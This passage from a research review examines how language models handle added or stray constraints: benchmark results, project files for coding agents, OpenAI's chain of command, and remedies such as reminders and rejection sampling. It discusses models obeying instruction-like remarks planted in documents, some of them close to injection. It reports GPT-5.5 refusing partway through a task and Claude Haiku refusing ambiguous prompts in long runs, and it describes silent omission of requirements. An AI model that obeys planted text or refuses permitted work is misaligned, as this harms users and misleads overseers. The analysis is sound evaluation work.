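| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.5% | 85.3% | 60.6% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.8% | 81.4% | 55.7% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 93.6% | 84.1% | 32.3% | 20.6% |

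Models can follow far more rules when the rules are simple and alike. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 given words. When given all 500, the best model included 68% of them. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in 2026 (*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*). The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize raised the number. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to leave words out at around 750, while GPT-5.5 still included 99% of 5,000, though it dipped once at 4,000.

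That result rests on few runs, and a report with 99% of the 5,000 words still leaves out about 50, so it would fail under strict scoring. New kinds of failure also appeared. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its whole output limit on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and refused to continue, explaining that it could not fit in all the words.

GPT-5.5 can thus include thousands of required words but usually fails at least one of seven mixed constraints. A model can satisfy a word requirement once, anywhere in a report, but it must follow a paragraph count or a letter ban through the last line. Arize concludes that developers can now put 2,000 instructions in one file. The word test doesn't support that conclusion for rules like the twelve in the example, because a model never has to determine whether a required word applies.

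### Which rules clash, and where they stand

Vasileva found little sign that rules interfere with each other. Failures on different constraints were almost independent, with an average correlation of 0.067, and only one of 601 pairs had a negative correlation, meaning that meeting one constraint went with failing the other. If rules did interfere, a developer could improve a prompt by separating or removing the worst pairs.

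*Instruction Stacking Collapse* instead reports frequent conflicts, most involving a rule that required JSON. The two results are compatible because Vasileva's software rejected combinations that no answer could satisfy, and because JSON changes the form of the whole answer, which affects rules on headings, lists or paragraphs. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a few conflicts. Its test, MOSAIC, asks for marketing emails, memos and similar texts under one to twenty constraints. Models that had to use given keywords were less likely to meet a target for easy reading (correlation of −0.28 for Llama-3.3-70B), presumably because some keywords were long.

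In MOSAIC, nearly all of the seven models followed a smaller share of the constraints once a prompt had more than 15. The kind of constraint mattered at least as much as the number. Models also differed on the same constraint, as when Llama-3.3-70B followed a rule to put the text in lists with dashes 98.6% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 8B followed it 7.0% of the time.

Purpura and colleagues also report that Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed rules near the start of the list more often, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models followed later ones more often. The advantage for early rules may partly come from how the scores were calculated. The score for the first rule averages over prompts of every length, but the score for the twentieth covers only prompts with twenty rules, which are harder. Later rules would therefore score worse even if position had no effect. This bias makes the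 advantage for later rules better evidence of a real effect.

Vasileva shuffled the order of up to twelve constraints and found that position hardly mattered. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found a bias towards earlier instructions, but Kutomanov notes that it was weak with few instructions and strongest at 150 to 200. The order of twelve rules is therefore probably unimportant for most models, but they may follow the last rules in a list of 200 less reliably.

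Whether a rule is in the user's request or in a separate document can matter much more. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested the same rule in each place and counted how often twelve agents broke it. In one of the two test conditions, gpt-oss-120b broke the rule in 12.9% of tasks when the rule was in the user's request and in 64.9% when it was in a document. The gap was 45 to 64 points for six of the models and about five points or less for the other six. A project file falls between the two because it is a document, but the agent's software normally inserts it into the prompt.

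### Do project files help coding agents?

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, compared coding agents with and without project files. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a standard set of programming problems from popular projects, and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such a file. Four agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder, attempted each task once per condition. A task counted as solved if the finished code passed a set of tests.

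On the new tasks, the developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, with gains for every agent except the one running Claude. Files written by a language model lowered it by 2% on the new tasks and by 0.5% on SWE-bench. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the machine-written ones. The machine-written files also increased costs by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the new tasks. The developers' files made agents take about three more steps per task.

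Poor instruction following doesn't explain the small gains. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which accounts for much of the added cost. Overviews of the project did not help them find the relevant code faster. A team that wants its agents to use uv would count the increased use as a success, but it doesn't raise the score, and a broken rule lowers the score only if the code then fails a test.

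Gloaguen and colleagues found that file length had no significant effect on their results. The developers' files ranged from 24 to 2,003 words. Any harm from irrelevant rules was therefore probably modest at these lengths, at least for passing tests.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller experiment on three projects, with three attempts at each task. He compared agents with and without a context file, and also let agents look up project notes when they needed them.

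| Condition | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, 15 tasks | Codex with GPT-5.5, 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file always in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Notes available on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to detect ordinary effects. Khatri estimated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point difference. When he examined attempts that had nearly succeeded, he found that the agents had made programming or design mistakes that no fact in the file would have prevented.

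One file did seem to save time. It included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes, much like rule 2 in the example. With the file in the prompt, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished 23% sooner. This covers only five tasks and could be chance, but it is plausible that the warning saved time by discouraging full test runs. A file can save work by preventing a slow habit, but it can also add work by requiring more checks. This may help explain why, as Khatri reports, Lulla and colleagues found that project files made agents faster while Gloaguen and colleagues found that they raised costs.

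### Keeping one rule for twenty steps

An agent may have to follow the same rule many times in one session. Suppose the coding assistant changes twenty functions, and each time there is a 0.99 probability that it updates the comment, as rule 1 requires. If the steps are independent, the chance that all twenty comments are up to date is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Nearly one session in five would leave an outdated comment, although the assistant follows the rule 99% of the time.

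Real steps are not independent, because they share a model, a prompt and a growing record of earlier work. An assistant that skips one comment may follow its own example and skip the next. If failures always came together, so that the assistant updated either all the comments or none, the chance of a perfect session would be 99%. If no session had more than one failure, it would be 1 − 20 × 0.01, or 80%. As long as every step has a 0.99 chance of success, dependence can raise the chance of a perfect session well above the 82% for independent steps but can lower it only slightly.

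A decline in reliability during the session would do more damage. If the probability of success fell steadily from 0.99 at the first step to 0.95 at the last, the chance of succeeding at all twenty would be about 54%, even if the steps were independent. Such a decline is realistic. Kutomanov cites SEQUOR, a test with 50-turn conversations, where accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last with a single constraint, and by more than 38% with several at once.

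Agents can also correct some of their mistakes. If the new rounding code is wrong, a failing test may lead the assistant to fix it, but an outdated comment won't make a test fail.

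## When is it right to ignore an added constraint?

Ten of the twelve rules in the coding assistant's file were irrelevant to the user's request, so the assistant was right to ignore them. A model can also be right to ignore a constraint that does seem to apply. The constraint may come from someone with no authority over the task, it may conflict with an instruction that takes priority, or the request may make no sense as written. Following the constraint in these cases is a mistake, and a test that counts every unmet constraint as a failure will mark good answers as bad.

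### Whose instructions count?

OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how the company's models should behave, includes rules for when to ignore an instruction. The Spec centres on a "chain of command", which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply when they come from different sources. Every instruction has a level of authority, and according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the levels since September 2025 have been, from highest to lowest, root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root covers the parts of the Spec that nobody can override in a conversation.

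Suppose a developer's system prompt requires all posts to be in plain text, and a user asks for headings. Developers outrank users in the chain of command, so the right answer has no headings, although a checker for the user's requirement would record a failure. But the chain of command does not generally allow a model to ignore instructions. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer partial answer. A pointless but harmless request about blank lines is unlikely to fall into any of these categories.

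The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, required models by default to treat instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as "information rather than instructions" (quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). Under that rule, the editor's comment in the pasted draft about sleep has no authority over the model. In September 2025, OpenAI clarified how models should handle mistaken instructions and implicitly quoted ones. In October 2025, it added that a model may sometimes treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects.

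That exception matters for agents. If a user asks the coding assistant to run the tests, and a note in the project lists a setting the tests need, the assistant should use that setting. The note is only text in a file, but the user would want the assistant to act on it. An evaluation that treated every instruction in a document as noise would therefore penalise some correct behaviour.

OpenAI's revisions also favour openness about what a model has not done. In the September 2025 version, OpenAI replaced the old style of refusal with "safe completion", which it expected to make answers near safety limits more helpful and transparent. It also asked agents to disclose irreversible actions. In the August 2026 version, it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises.

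Models don't always follow these rules. OpenAI measured how well its models comply with the whole Spec and reported scores of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI designed the test itself. The scores also cover personality and tone, among other things, so they don't measure how often a model obeys a sentence it should have ignored.

### When the developer and the user disagree

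In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested conflicting instructions in isolation by putting one constraint in the system prompt and a contradictory one in the user's message. For example, the system prompt might require at least ten sentences while the user asks for a blog post about Japan in fewer than five. The researchers combined 100 tasks with six such conflicts and used both placements of each pair of constraints, which made 1,200 prompts. They also wrote a longer, more natural version of each prompt.

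The table shows how often the models followed a single constraint when nothing contradicted it, how often they followed the system prompt's constraint when constraints conflicted, and how often they mentioned the conflict.

| Model | One constraint alone (short prompts) | System constraint followed in a conflict | Conflict mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 86.4% | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| Llama-8B | 80.3% | 10.1% | 15.9% |
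| Llama-70B | 89.9% | 16.4% | 20.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 29.9% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 40.8% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 45.8% | 2.2% |

No model followed the higher-ranking constraint even half the time. Every model could usually follow the same constraints one at a time, so inability doesn't explain this result.

Some of the noncompliance may be reasonable, because developers often write layout rules as defaults and wouldn't mind if a user asked for something shorter. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt makes clear that the rule is not a default. With that sentence, compliance on the short prompts rose from 47.0% to 63.8% for GPT-4o and from 20.3% to 32.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models were still unreliable, but the test without the sentence probably overstates the problem.

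Models that mentioned the conflict did not always make the right choice. Llama-70B mentioned it most often, but those answers followed the user's constraint (37.7%) more often than the system's (30.7%). Of the roughly 144 GPT-4o answers that mentioned the conflict, only one followed the user's constraint, about half followed the system's, and the rest satisfied neither. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Qwen-7B mentioned the conflict in only about 32, 26 and 1 of their 1,200 answers, too few to show which constraint they tend to follow when they mention it.

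Geng and colleagues also compared the system prompt with social cues. They put both constraints in the user's message and attributed one to a CEO and the other to an intern, or one to 90% of experts and the other to a minority. Their measure is the priority adherence ratio,

*R*₁ / (*R*₁ + *R*₂),

where *R*₁ is the share of answers that meet only the higher-ranking constraint and *R*₂ the share that meet only the lower-ranking one. GPT-4o mini scored 47.5% when the system prompt held the higher-ranking constraint and 77.8% when most experts supported it. For Qwen-7B the figures were 14.4% and 65.8%. Geng and colleagues conclude that models respond more to social hierarchy than to the official one.

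The comparison favours the social cues. The order of the two constraints varied in the social version, so a model that ignored rank would score about 50%. In the system-prompt version, the higher-ranking constraint always came first and the lower-ranking one was next to the task in the user's message, which may have given it an advantage. Measured against 50%, the effect of expert consensus is moderate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.4% on the CEO and the intern, so it followed the intern about twice as often as the CEO.

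All six models are old. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and its successors score higher on OpenAI's own test of the Spec, so newer models probably handle these conflicts better.

### Stray remarks in a document

A model has to choose between contradictory instructions, but a stray remark in a document usually contradicts nothing, so the model can obey it by mistake and still do the task. Su and colleagues published DistractionIF in May 2026 to measure this mistake. Each test case has a task, such as translating or making a table, and a reference text containing three remarks that look like instructions. The researchers drew these remarks at random from about 40 kinds, including requests for JSON, limits on the number of sentences, and requests for an explanation suitable for a child.

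In one case, the user asks for the names, places, times and events in an email about a server failure. Colleagues have left comments in the email. One wants text for the mobile display to wrap every 15 characters, another wants any Python code to follow a style standard, and a manager wants a numbered list in the weekly summary. None of these comments applies to the user's request, so the model should extract the facts and ignore all three.

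GPT-4o judges each answer on five criteria. The answer must do the task, ignore each of the three remarks and keep the format the task requires. It passes only if it meets all five.

Su and colleagues used three layouts. In the first, the user pastes the instruction and the text together. In the second, the user sends the text, the model acknowledges it, and the user sends the instruction in the next message. In the third, the instruction is in the system prompt and the user's message contains only the text. Before any extra training, Qwen3-8B did better when the text and the instruction were separate, passing 63.4% of cases in the second layout and 60.0% in the third, compared with 54.0% in the first.

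Most surprisingly, in the Qwen3 family without reasoning, the average pass rate over the three layouts fell from 65.97% for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 37.6% for the largest, with 235 billion. (Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training.) This kind of decline, called inverse scaling, is unusual because larger models in a family normally follow instructions better.

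Reasoning lowered the scores of Qwen3's dense models, which have up to 32 billion parameters and use all of them for every token. It raised the scores of all three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Su and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps once a model is large enough and has this design. Size is unlikely to be the main reason, because the smallest of the three has 30 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the largest dense model. The design or training of those models is a more likely explanation.

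The leading commercial models, including versions of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, generally did better than the rest, though none reliably ignored the remarks in every layout. Su and colleagues also tested DeepSeek and Kimi models. Sending the text in a separate message sometimes helped the mid-sized models, but the improvement didn't consistently carry over to the other two layouts. Gemini 3 Pro's results should be read with some caution because it also wrote the test cases and reference answers.

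### Do larger models get distracted more?

The fall from 66% to 38% is too large to dismiss, but it comes from one family of models, Qwen3. The commercial models did well, which suggests that a capable model need not be easy to distract. Size had no consistent effect in Geng and colleagues' experiment, where Llama-70B beat Llama-8B but GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-4o mini. Within Qwen3, most of the fall happens above 8 billion parameters, since Qwen3-8B averages 59.1%, only seven points below the smallest model. The largest Qwen3 model is a mixture-of-experts model with no dense counterpart of the same size.

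The scoring rule also enlarges the gap. If the five criteria were independent and equally hard, a model that met each one 92% of the time would pass 66% of the cases, and one that met each 82% of the time would pass about 37%. A ten-point difference on each criterion would become a difference of almost thirty points in the pass rate.

The models never process the same texts without the remarks, which is a weakness in the design. A model that habitually puts extracted facts in a numbered list will fail the case about the server failure, whether or not the manager's comment influenced it. Larger models may simply use more elaborate formatting.

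The opposite error occurs in another case, where the user asks for the category that best fits a chat between engineers. Two of the stray remarks ban mathematical formulas and require a style standard for code. The right answer, "2. Code Refactoring", contains no formulas and no code, so a model that obeyed both remarks would give the same answer as one that ignored them. Su and colleagues checked all the criteria by hand and corrected mismatches in about 2% of the test cases, but this check would not find criteria that are accurate but uninformative.

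The judge, GPT-4o, adds some uncertainty. It receives a description of the stray remarks and a warning to check whether the model followed them, so it might mistake an unrelated choice of layout for obedience. Su and colleagues compared its verdicts with their own on 200 cases per model and found few disagreements, mostly on borderline cases, though they report no rate. Some of the remarks are also closer to an attack than to an editor's note, since five of the 38 kinds in their published list tell the model to change its task or priorities. With three random draws, about a third of the texts would contain at least one of these five.

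Small models may also pass because they don't notice the remarks. Su and colleagues give a similar explanation, attributing the small models' success to limited capacity. Passing this way wouldn't show good judgement, just as a person who can't read the editor's comment shows none by not acting on it. Failed attempts to obey the remarks can't explain the scores on their own. Qwen3-0.6B follows all the constraints in 58.0% of IFEval prompts. If it had tried to obey every remark and succeeded about that often, it would have obeyed none of the three in only about 7% of cases. It must therefore have made no attempt in most cases, either because it recognised the remarks as data or because it never registered them as requests. DistractionIF can't distinguish these two explanations.

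### How probable is the distracted answer?

Su and colleagues looked for the cause of the decline in the probabilities that models assign to good and bad answers. They took 131 severe failures by Qwen3-235B, the largest model, and paired each bad answer with a correct one by Gemini 3 Pro. They then measured the perplexity of both for six smaller Qwen3 models. For an answer of *N* tokens *x*₁ to *x*_N, perplexity is

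PPL = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 4 means each token was about as hard for the model to predict as a choice among four equally likely options. The "robustness margin ratio" is the perplexity of the distracted answer divided by that of the correct one. A higher ratio means the model favours the correct answer more strongly.

| Model | Correct answer | Distracted answer | Ratio | Model's own answer |
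|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.33 | 11.96 | 2.24 | 1.76 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.98 | 15.27 | 2.55 | 1.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.85 | 8.77 | 1.81 | 1.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.00 | 5.80 | 1.45 | 1.61 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.37 | 4.46 | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.85 | 3.69 | 1.30 | 1.80 |

The ratio falls as model size increases from 1.7 billion parameters. Su and colleagues infer that larger models lose the ability to tell distracted behaviour from correct behaviour, and they describe the two as statistically indistinguishable for the 32B model.

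This claim is too strong, because perplexity is an average per token and small differences multiply over a whole answer. If both answers had 100 tokens, a perplexity ratio of 1.30 would make the correct one more than 100 billion times as probable as the distracted one. The last column also shows that neither answer resembles what the models write themselves, so the comparison is between two texts they were unlikely to produce.

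Larger models predict almost all text better, which accounts for part of the fall in the ratio regardless of distraction. From the smallest model to the 32B model, the logarithm of the perplexity falls by 37% for the correct answers. The same percentage fall for the distracted answers would alone have lowered the ratio from 2.24 to about 1.66. The rest of the fall could come from style. Qwen3-235B wrote every distracted answer, and the larger models in its family probably write more like it than the smaller ones do, whereas another company's model wrote the correct answers. A fairer comparison would use correct and distracted answers written by the same model.

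The ratio is also only loosely related to behaviour. When Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to ignore such remarks, its pass rate in the first layout rose by 12 points, but the ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51.

### Requests that need a question back

Sometimes no answer to the request would be right, and the model should ask what the user means. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta (2026) examined how often models over-comply, which means giving a substantive answer when the prompt calls for a question, a refusal or a deferral. Gupta tested four models, one each from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, on 400 prompts that were underspecified, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical. Each model received every prompt under two system prompts, one of which told it to ask for clarification.

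The rates ranged from 58.0% to 98.8%. Telling models to ask for clarification reduced over-compliance in only one, GPT-4.1 mini. This agrees with Geng and colleagues' finding that models rarely mention a contradiction, and suggests that most will attempt an impossible prompt without pointing out the problem.

Some of the four kinds of prompt are clearer cases than others, though. An underspecified request often has a sensible default, whereas a contradictory one has no correct answer. Someone who asks for "a post about sleep" without naming the readers probably prefers a post for general readers to a list of questions. It may be better still if the response says that it assumed general readers.

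At first, Gupta also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused ambiguous prompts in long runs, which no other model did. A revised analysis traced this to sending the prompts one after another in the same conversation, where each refusal stayed in view and presumably encouraged the next. The pattern disappeared when each prompt had its own session. Over-compliance remained common when Gupta repeated the revised experiment three times, extended the human checks and used both a broad and a strict definition of it.

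### What a test has to record

Suppose someone asks for a post of at least 400 words about sleep, and the model writes 420 words with headings. Whether it should have used plain text depends on circumstances that a word count doesn't reflect.

| Where the plain-text rule came from | What the model told the user | Word count | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own request | Nothing | Pass | Silent omission |
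| The user's own request | That it had used headings instead | Pass | Open refusal, honest but unhelpful |
| An editor's comment in a pasted draft | Nothing | Pass | Correct |
| A rule for newsletters, when the post is for a website | Nothing | Pass | Correct |
| The user's request, against a system prompt that requires headings | Nothing | Pass | Right choice, but the user should hear why |

IFEval++ would give all five answers the same score, because it doesn't score the added constraint. DistractionIF could score the third as correct, but it has no matching case in which the user makes the same request and the model should follow it.

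A fuller test would first label every added sentence with its source, the person it addresses and whether its condition holds. It would then run the same task three times, with the sentence in the user's request, in the document, and absent. Let *u*, *d* and *n* be the shares of answers that meet the constraint in these three conditions. The effect of the user's request is *u* − *n*, and the effect of the sentence in the document is *d* − *n*. Suppose a model uses numbered lists in 30% of its answers without being asked, in 95% when the user asks for them, and in 35% when a comment in the document does. The user's request raises the rate by 65 percentage points, and the comment raises it by 5. Without the third condition, a researcher would record a failure rate of 35%. A model that ignores every added sentence would have equal values of *u*, *d* and *n*, so the test would distinguish it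 from a model that follows the user and ignores only the comment.

The test also has to record what the model tells the user, which is harder to automate than a word count. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two automatic ways of detecting refusals with the labels of three people. On the answers where the people agreed, a trained classifier matched them 96.3% of the time and a search for typical refusal phrases matched them 90.0% of the time. Over all the answers, the classifier's agreement with the majority fell to 89.5%. The difficult answers asked for clarification, corrected the question, or admitted a limitation and then helped in part. A good response to a flawed constraint is likely to do some of these things, and Gupta's rule-based scoring may have been less accurate on such responses too.

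The reason a model refuses matters, as well as whether it refuses. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts answers first by whether the model complied fully, partly or not at all, and then by the reason it gave. It reports that 23% of the refusals gave no reason and only 1% cited something the model couldn't do. Most cited ethics, so these shares wouldn't carry over to requests about layout. But the same categories would be useful there, because a user who reads only "I can't help with that" can't tell whether the length, the layout or the topic was the obstacle.

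Finally, the test needs prompts that look suspicious but deserve a normal answer. Otherwise a model could score well by refusing whenever in doubt. Ai2, a research institute, built a test of when models should decline. Its *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* gives the example "How to break into the car detailing business?", which a model might mistake for a question about burgling cars. For added constraints, the equivalent would be a request that looks like a stray remark but does come from the user, such as "(that's the whole text, and please keep my headings)" at the end of a pasted draft.

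## What makes models more reliable under added constraints?

Any user can reword a prompt or ask again. Developers who control the surrounding software can also check answers, split the work into stages or train the model further. Researchers have tested each kind of remedy, though mostly on small open models.

### Changing the prompt

In their main tests, Qi and colleagues put the self-evident constraints after the task. They also tried three other arrangements with six models on maths problems. In the first, they put the constraints before the task. In the second, they told the model to prioritise a correct solution over the constraints. In the third, they told it to think first and then write an answer that met the constraints. The table gives each arrangement's SustainScore, which is the share of previously solved problems that the model still solved.

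| Model | Standard order | Constraints first | Task as priority | Think first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.5% | 80.5% | 86.3% | 84.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.2% | 86.8% | 90.0% | 88.9% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 91.1% | 94.6% | 92.3% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.3% | 90.6% | 90.9% | 89.8% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9% | 87.9% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.3% | 91.4% | 91.2% | 91.3% |
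| Average | 89.4% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 87.1% |

No arrangement helped every model. Making the task the priority raised the average by only half a point, and its largest gain, for Llama-3.1-8B, amounts to about 16 problems. Putting the constraints first raised one model's score by 3.5 points and lowered another's by 6. GLM-Z1-32B lost 12 points when the prompt included an instruction to think first. That model already reasons at length, and Qi and colleagues limited every answer to 8,192 tokens, so the extra instruction may have pushed some answers past the limit.

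Qi and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from the models, not the design of the prompt. Three templates on one kind of task are too few to establish that. Since SustainScore doesn't check the constraints, a prompt that led a model to ignore them could also score well in this table.

General encouragement doesn't seem to help either. Dong and colleagues tried six system prompts on IFEval++, and the one that urged the model to follow instructions well brought no improvement. Prompts that gave the model a persona lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%. One persona clearly harmed Qwen3-8B but had little or no effect on Llama-3.3-70B, so developers who want a persona should test it on the model they plan to use.

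Dong and colleagues also suggest predicting which prompts a model will follow and choosing among them. A developer could write several versions of a request and send the one predicted to work best. Their best predictor, the probe of the model's hidden state, requires access to that state and is often wrong. It may do even worse at choosing between versions of a single request if it mainly recognises hard types of constraint, since all the versions contain the same types.

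### Reminders and shorter lists

Another easy remedy is a reminder near the end of the prompt. Mittal tested this by giving models an IFEval prompt, such as a request for an article entirely in capital letters, and adding a second task. The reminder version put the constraint under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and ended with a sentence telling the model to remember it. The table shows the share of answers that met the constraint with the ordinary prompt and with the reminder.

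| Second task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge question | 82.2% → 93.3% | 83.0% → 92.2% | 87.8% → 92.2% |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% → 94.8% | 78.5% → 91.5% | 81.9% → 90.0% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7% → 92.6% | 72.2% → 100% | 70.4% → 98.1% |
| News article to summarise | 77.5% → 98.4% | 78.9% → 100% | 86.8% → 100% |

These gains are large, but the reminder version also dropped the original task of writing the article, so a model only had to solve the arithmetic problem in capital letters. Its answers averaged 317 tokens, compared with 624 for the ordinary prompt, and the shorter length alone could make the constraint easier to meet.

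In a smaller experiment, Mittal tested the final sentence separately by comparing prompts with and without it. With one constraint and one arithmetic problem, o4-mini and Llama complied every time in both versions, so the sentence could not improve their compliance. Across all combinations of up to five constraints and three problems, it raised the share of answers that met every constraint by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. The effect in single combinations ranged from a 25-point gain to a 20-point loss, but each condition had only about ten prompts, so a few answers could produce swings of that size. The sentence probably helps a little, but most of the gain in the table must come from the simpler job or the more prominent constraint.

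A reminder seems most promising for constraints that apply at the end of an answer. When Mittal added an arithmetic problem to the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek's compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points, while its compliance with word bans didn't change. (Mittal tested only six prompts of each type.) But the reminder doesn't prevent losses in task accuracy, since the losses Mittal found on MMLU and GSM8K occurred with the reminder in the prompt.

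Removing constraints is more effective, at least for some models. With one arithmetic problem, cutting the number of constraints from five to two raised the share of answers that met them all from 55% to 97.5% for o4-mini, from 55% to 70% for DeepSeek and from 80% to 100% for Llama. Part of any such rise comes from having fewer constraints to miss, which is enough to explain DeepSeek's. If the constraints are independent, its 70% success rate with two implies about 84% for each and 41% with five, below its actual 55%. The same calculation for o4-mini gives 94% with five constraints, far above its actual 55%, so the extra constraints apparently made the others harder to meet.

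All the constraints in that experiment applied to the answer. The evidence is weaker for irrelevant rules, such as the ten in the coding assistant's file that were unrelated to rounding invoices. In Khatri's small experiment, coding agents that looked up project notes on demand did no better than agents with the whole file in the prompt. Trimming a list may also improve task performance little unless very few rules remain, since most of the drop in performance in Qi and colleagues' keyword test came with the first five keywords.

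### More reasoning

Some models let the user set how much they reason before answering. Dong and colleagues tested four of these models on IFEval++ at different settings. More reasoning usually improved reliability, most clearly for GPT-5 mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable. In the reasoning that Dong and colleagues read, models worked out what the user wanted and adapted their answers to it, which might make them less sensitive to small changes in wording.

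This appears to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that 13 of 14 models met fewer IFEval constraints when they reasoned step by step. But Li and colleagues compared reasoning with answering directly, whereas Dong and colleagues compared different amounts of reasoning in models with a built-in setting for it. Even among such models, the effect is hard to predict, because it differed between Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, which belong to the same family.

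The best reasoning setting also depends on the task. On DistractionIF, reasoning made Qwen3's dense models, including Qwen3-14B, more likely to act on stray remarks in a document. A developer who increases reasoning to get word counts right could therefore make document processing worse, and would pay for the extra tokens with every request.

### Several attempts and a checker

Rejection sampling means generating several answers and keeping one that passes a check. Suppose a model writes a long enough post about sleep in 70% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that three attempts all fail is 0.3³, or 2.7%, so at least one passes 97.3% of the time. For a group of ten equally hard cousin prompts, the chance of passing all ten rises from 3% with one attempt per prompt to 76% with three.

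If the software allows up to three attempts but stops at the first answer that passes, it makes 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 = 1.39 attempts on average. Generating all three at once uses more compute but takes less time.

Dong and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1 and counted a group of ten prompts as passed if each had at least one passing answer. Reliable@10 rose steeply with the number of samples and levelled off at about twelve samples per prompt. With three samples per prompt, Qwen3-4B improved from 52.5% to above 71.0%, which was the score of the best open model, Llama-3.3-70B, with one answer per prompt. Llama would presumably improve with three samples too, so the comparison shows that extra attempts help but not that the two models are equally reliable.

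Real samples gain less than the 70% example suggests, because prompts differ in difficulty. If the model passes half the prompts 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, its average is still 70%. Three attempts raise the easier half to almost 100% but the harder half only to 83%, for an average of about 92%. At the extreme, if the model always passes 70% of prompts and never passes the rest, extra attempts don't raise the average at all.

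Actual results lie between these cases. When Qwen3-8B answered each IFEval prompt ten times, all its failures fell on fewer than a third of the prompts. This concentration probably also explains why the gains level off at about twelve samples, since the groups that still fail are likely to contain a prompt that the model almost never passes.

The method depends on the checker. Without one, the user has three posts and doesn't know which are long enough, and choosing at random brings the success rate back to 70%. A poor checker also limits the gain. If a judge accepts every good answer but also one bad answer in five, keeping the first accepted answer gives a good result 91% of the time with three attempts, and more attempts can't raise that above 92%.

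Dong and colleagues assumed that a suitable checker was available, but acknowledge that one may be difficult to obtain outside tasks like those in IFEval. For format constraints, they suggest a language model could extract the requirements from the prompt and code could then test them. In the sleep example, the checker should cover the blank lines as well as the 400 words, or it may keep a post that breaks the user's second request, though neither check would reject bad advice about sleep.

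### Solving first and formatting afterwards

If a constraint interferes with a task, a developer can keep the two apart. Deng, Kung and Peng (2025), in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*, do this while the model writes. In their method, Deco-G, the language model receives only the task, and a separate module handles the format. For each possible next token, the module estimates the chance that the finished answer will comply with the format. Deco-G combines this with the language model's own probability:

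*P*(next token) ∝ *P*(token, from the model) × *P*(compliance, from the module)^γ,

where γ sets how strongly the format influences the choice. Suppose an answer must contain the phrase "The final answer is". After writing "The", the model gives "total" a probability of 60% and "final" 10%, while the module estimates a 5% chance of compliance after "total" and 90% after "final". With γ = 1, the products are 0.03 and 0.09, so "final" becomes three times as likely as "total".

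The module makes these estimates quickly by using a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text. Deng and colleagues trained one for each language model on more than a million of its answers to a thousand instructions.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K. In the first three columns, the required format was the phrase "The final answer is".

| Model | Phrase requested in the prompt | Phrase enforced by ordinary software | Phrase through Deco-G | JSON requested in the prompt |
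|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.3% | 81.3% | 85.2% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.6% | 82.7% | 88.6% | 74.8% |
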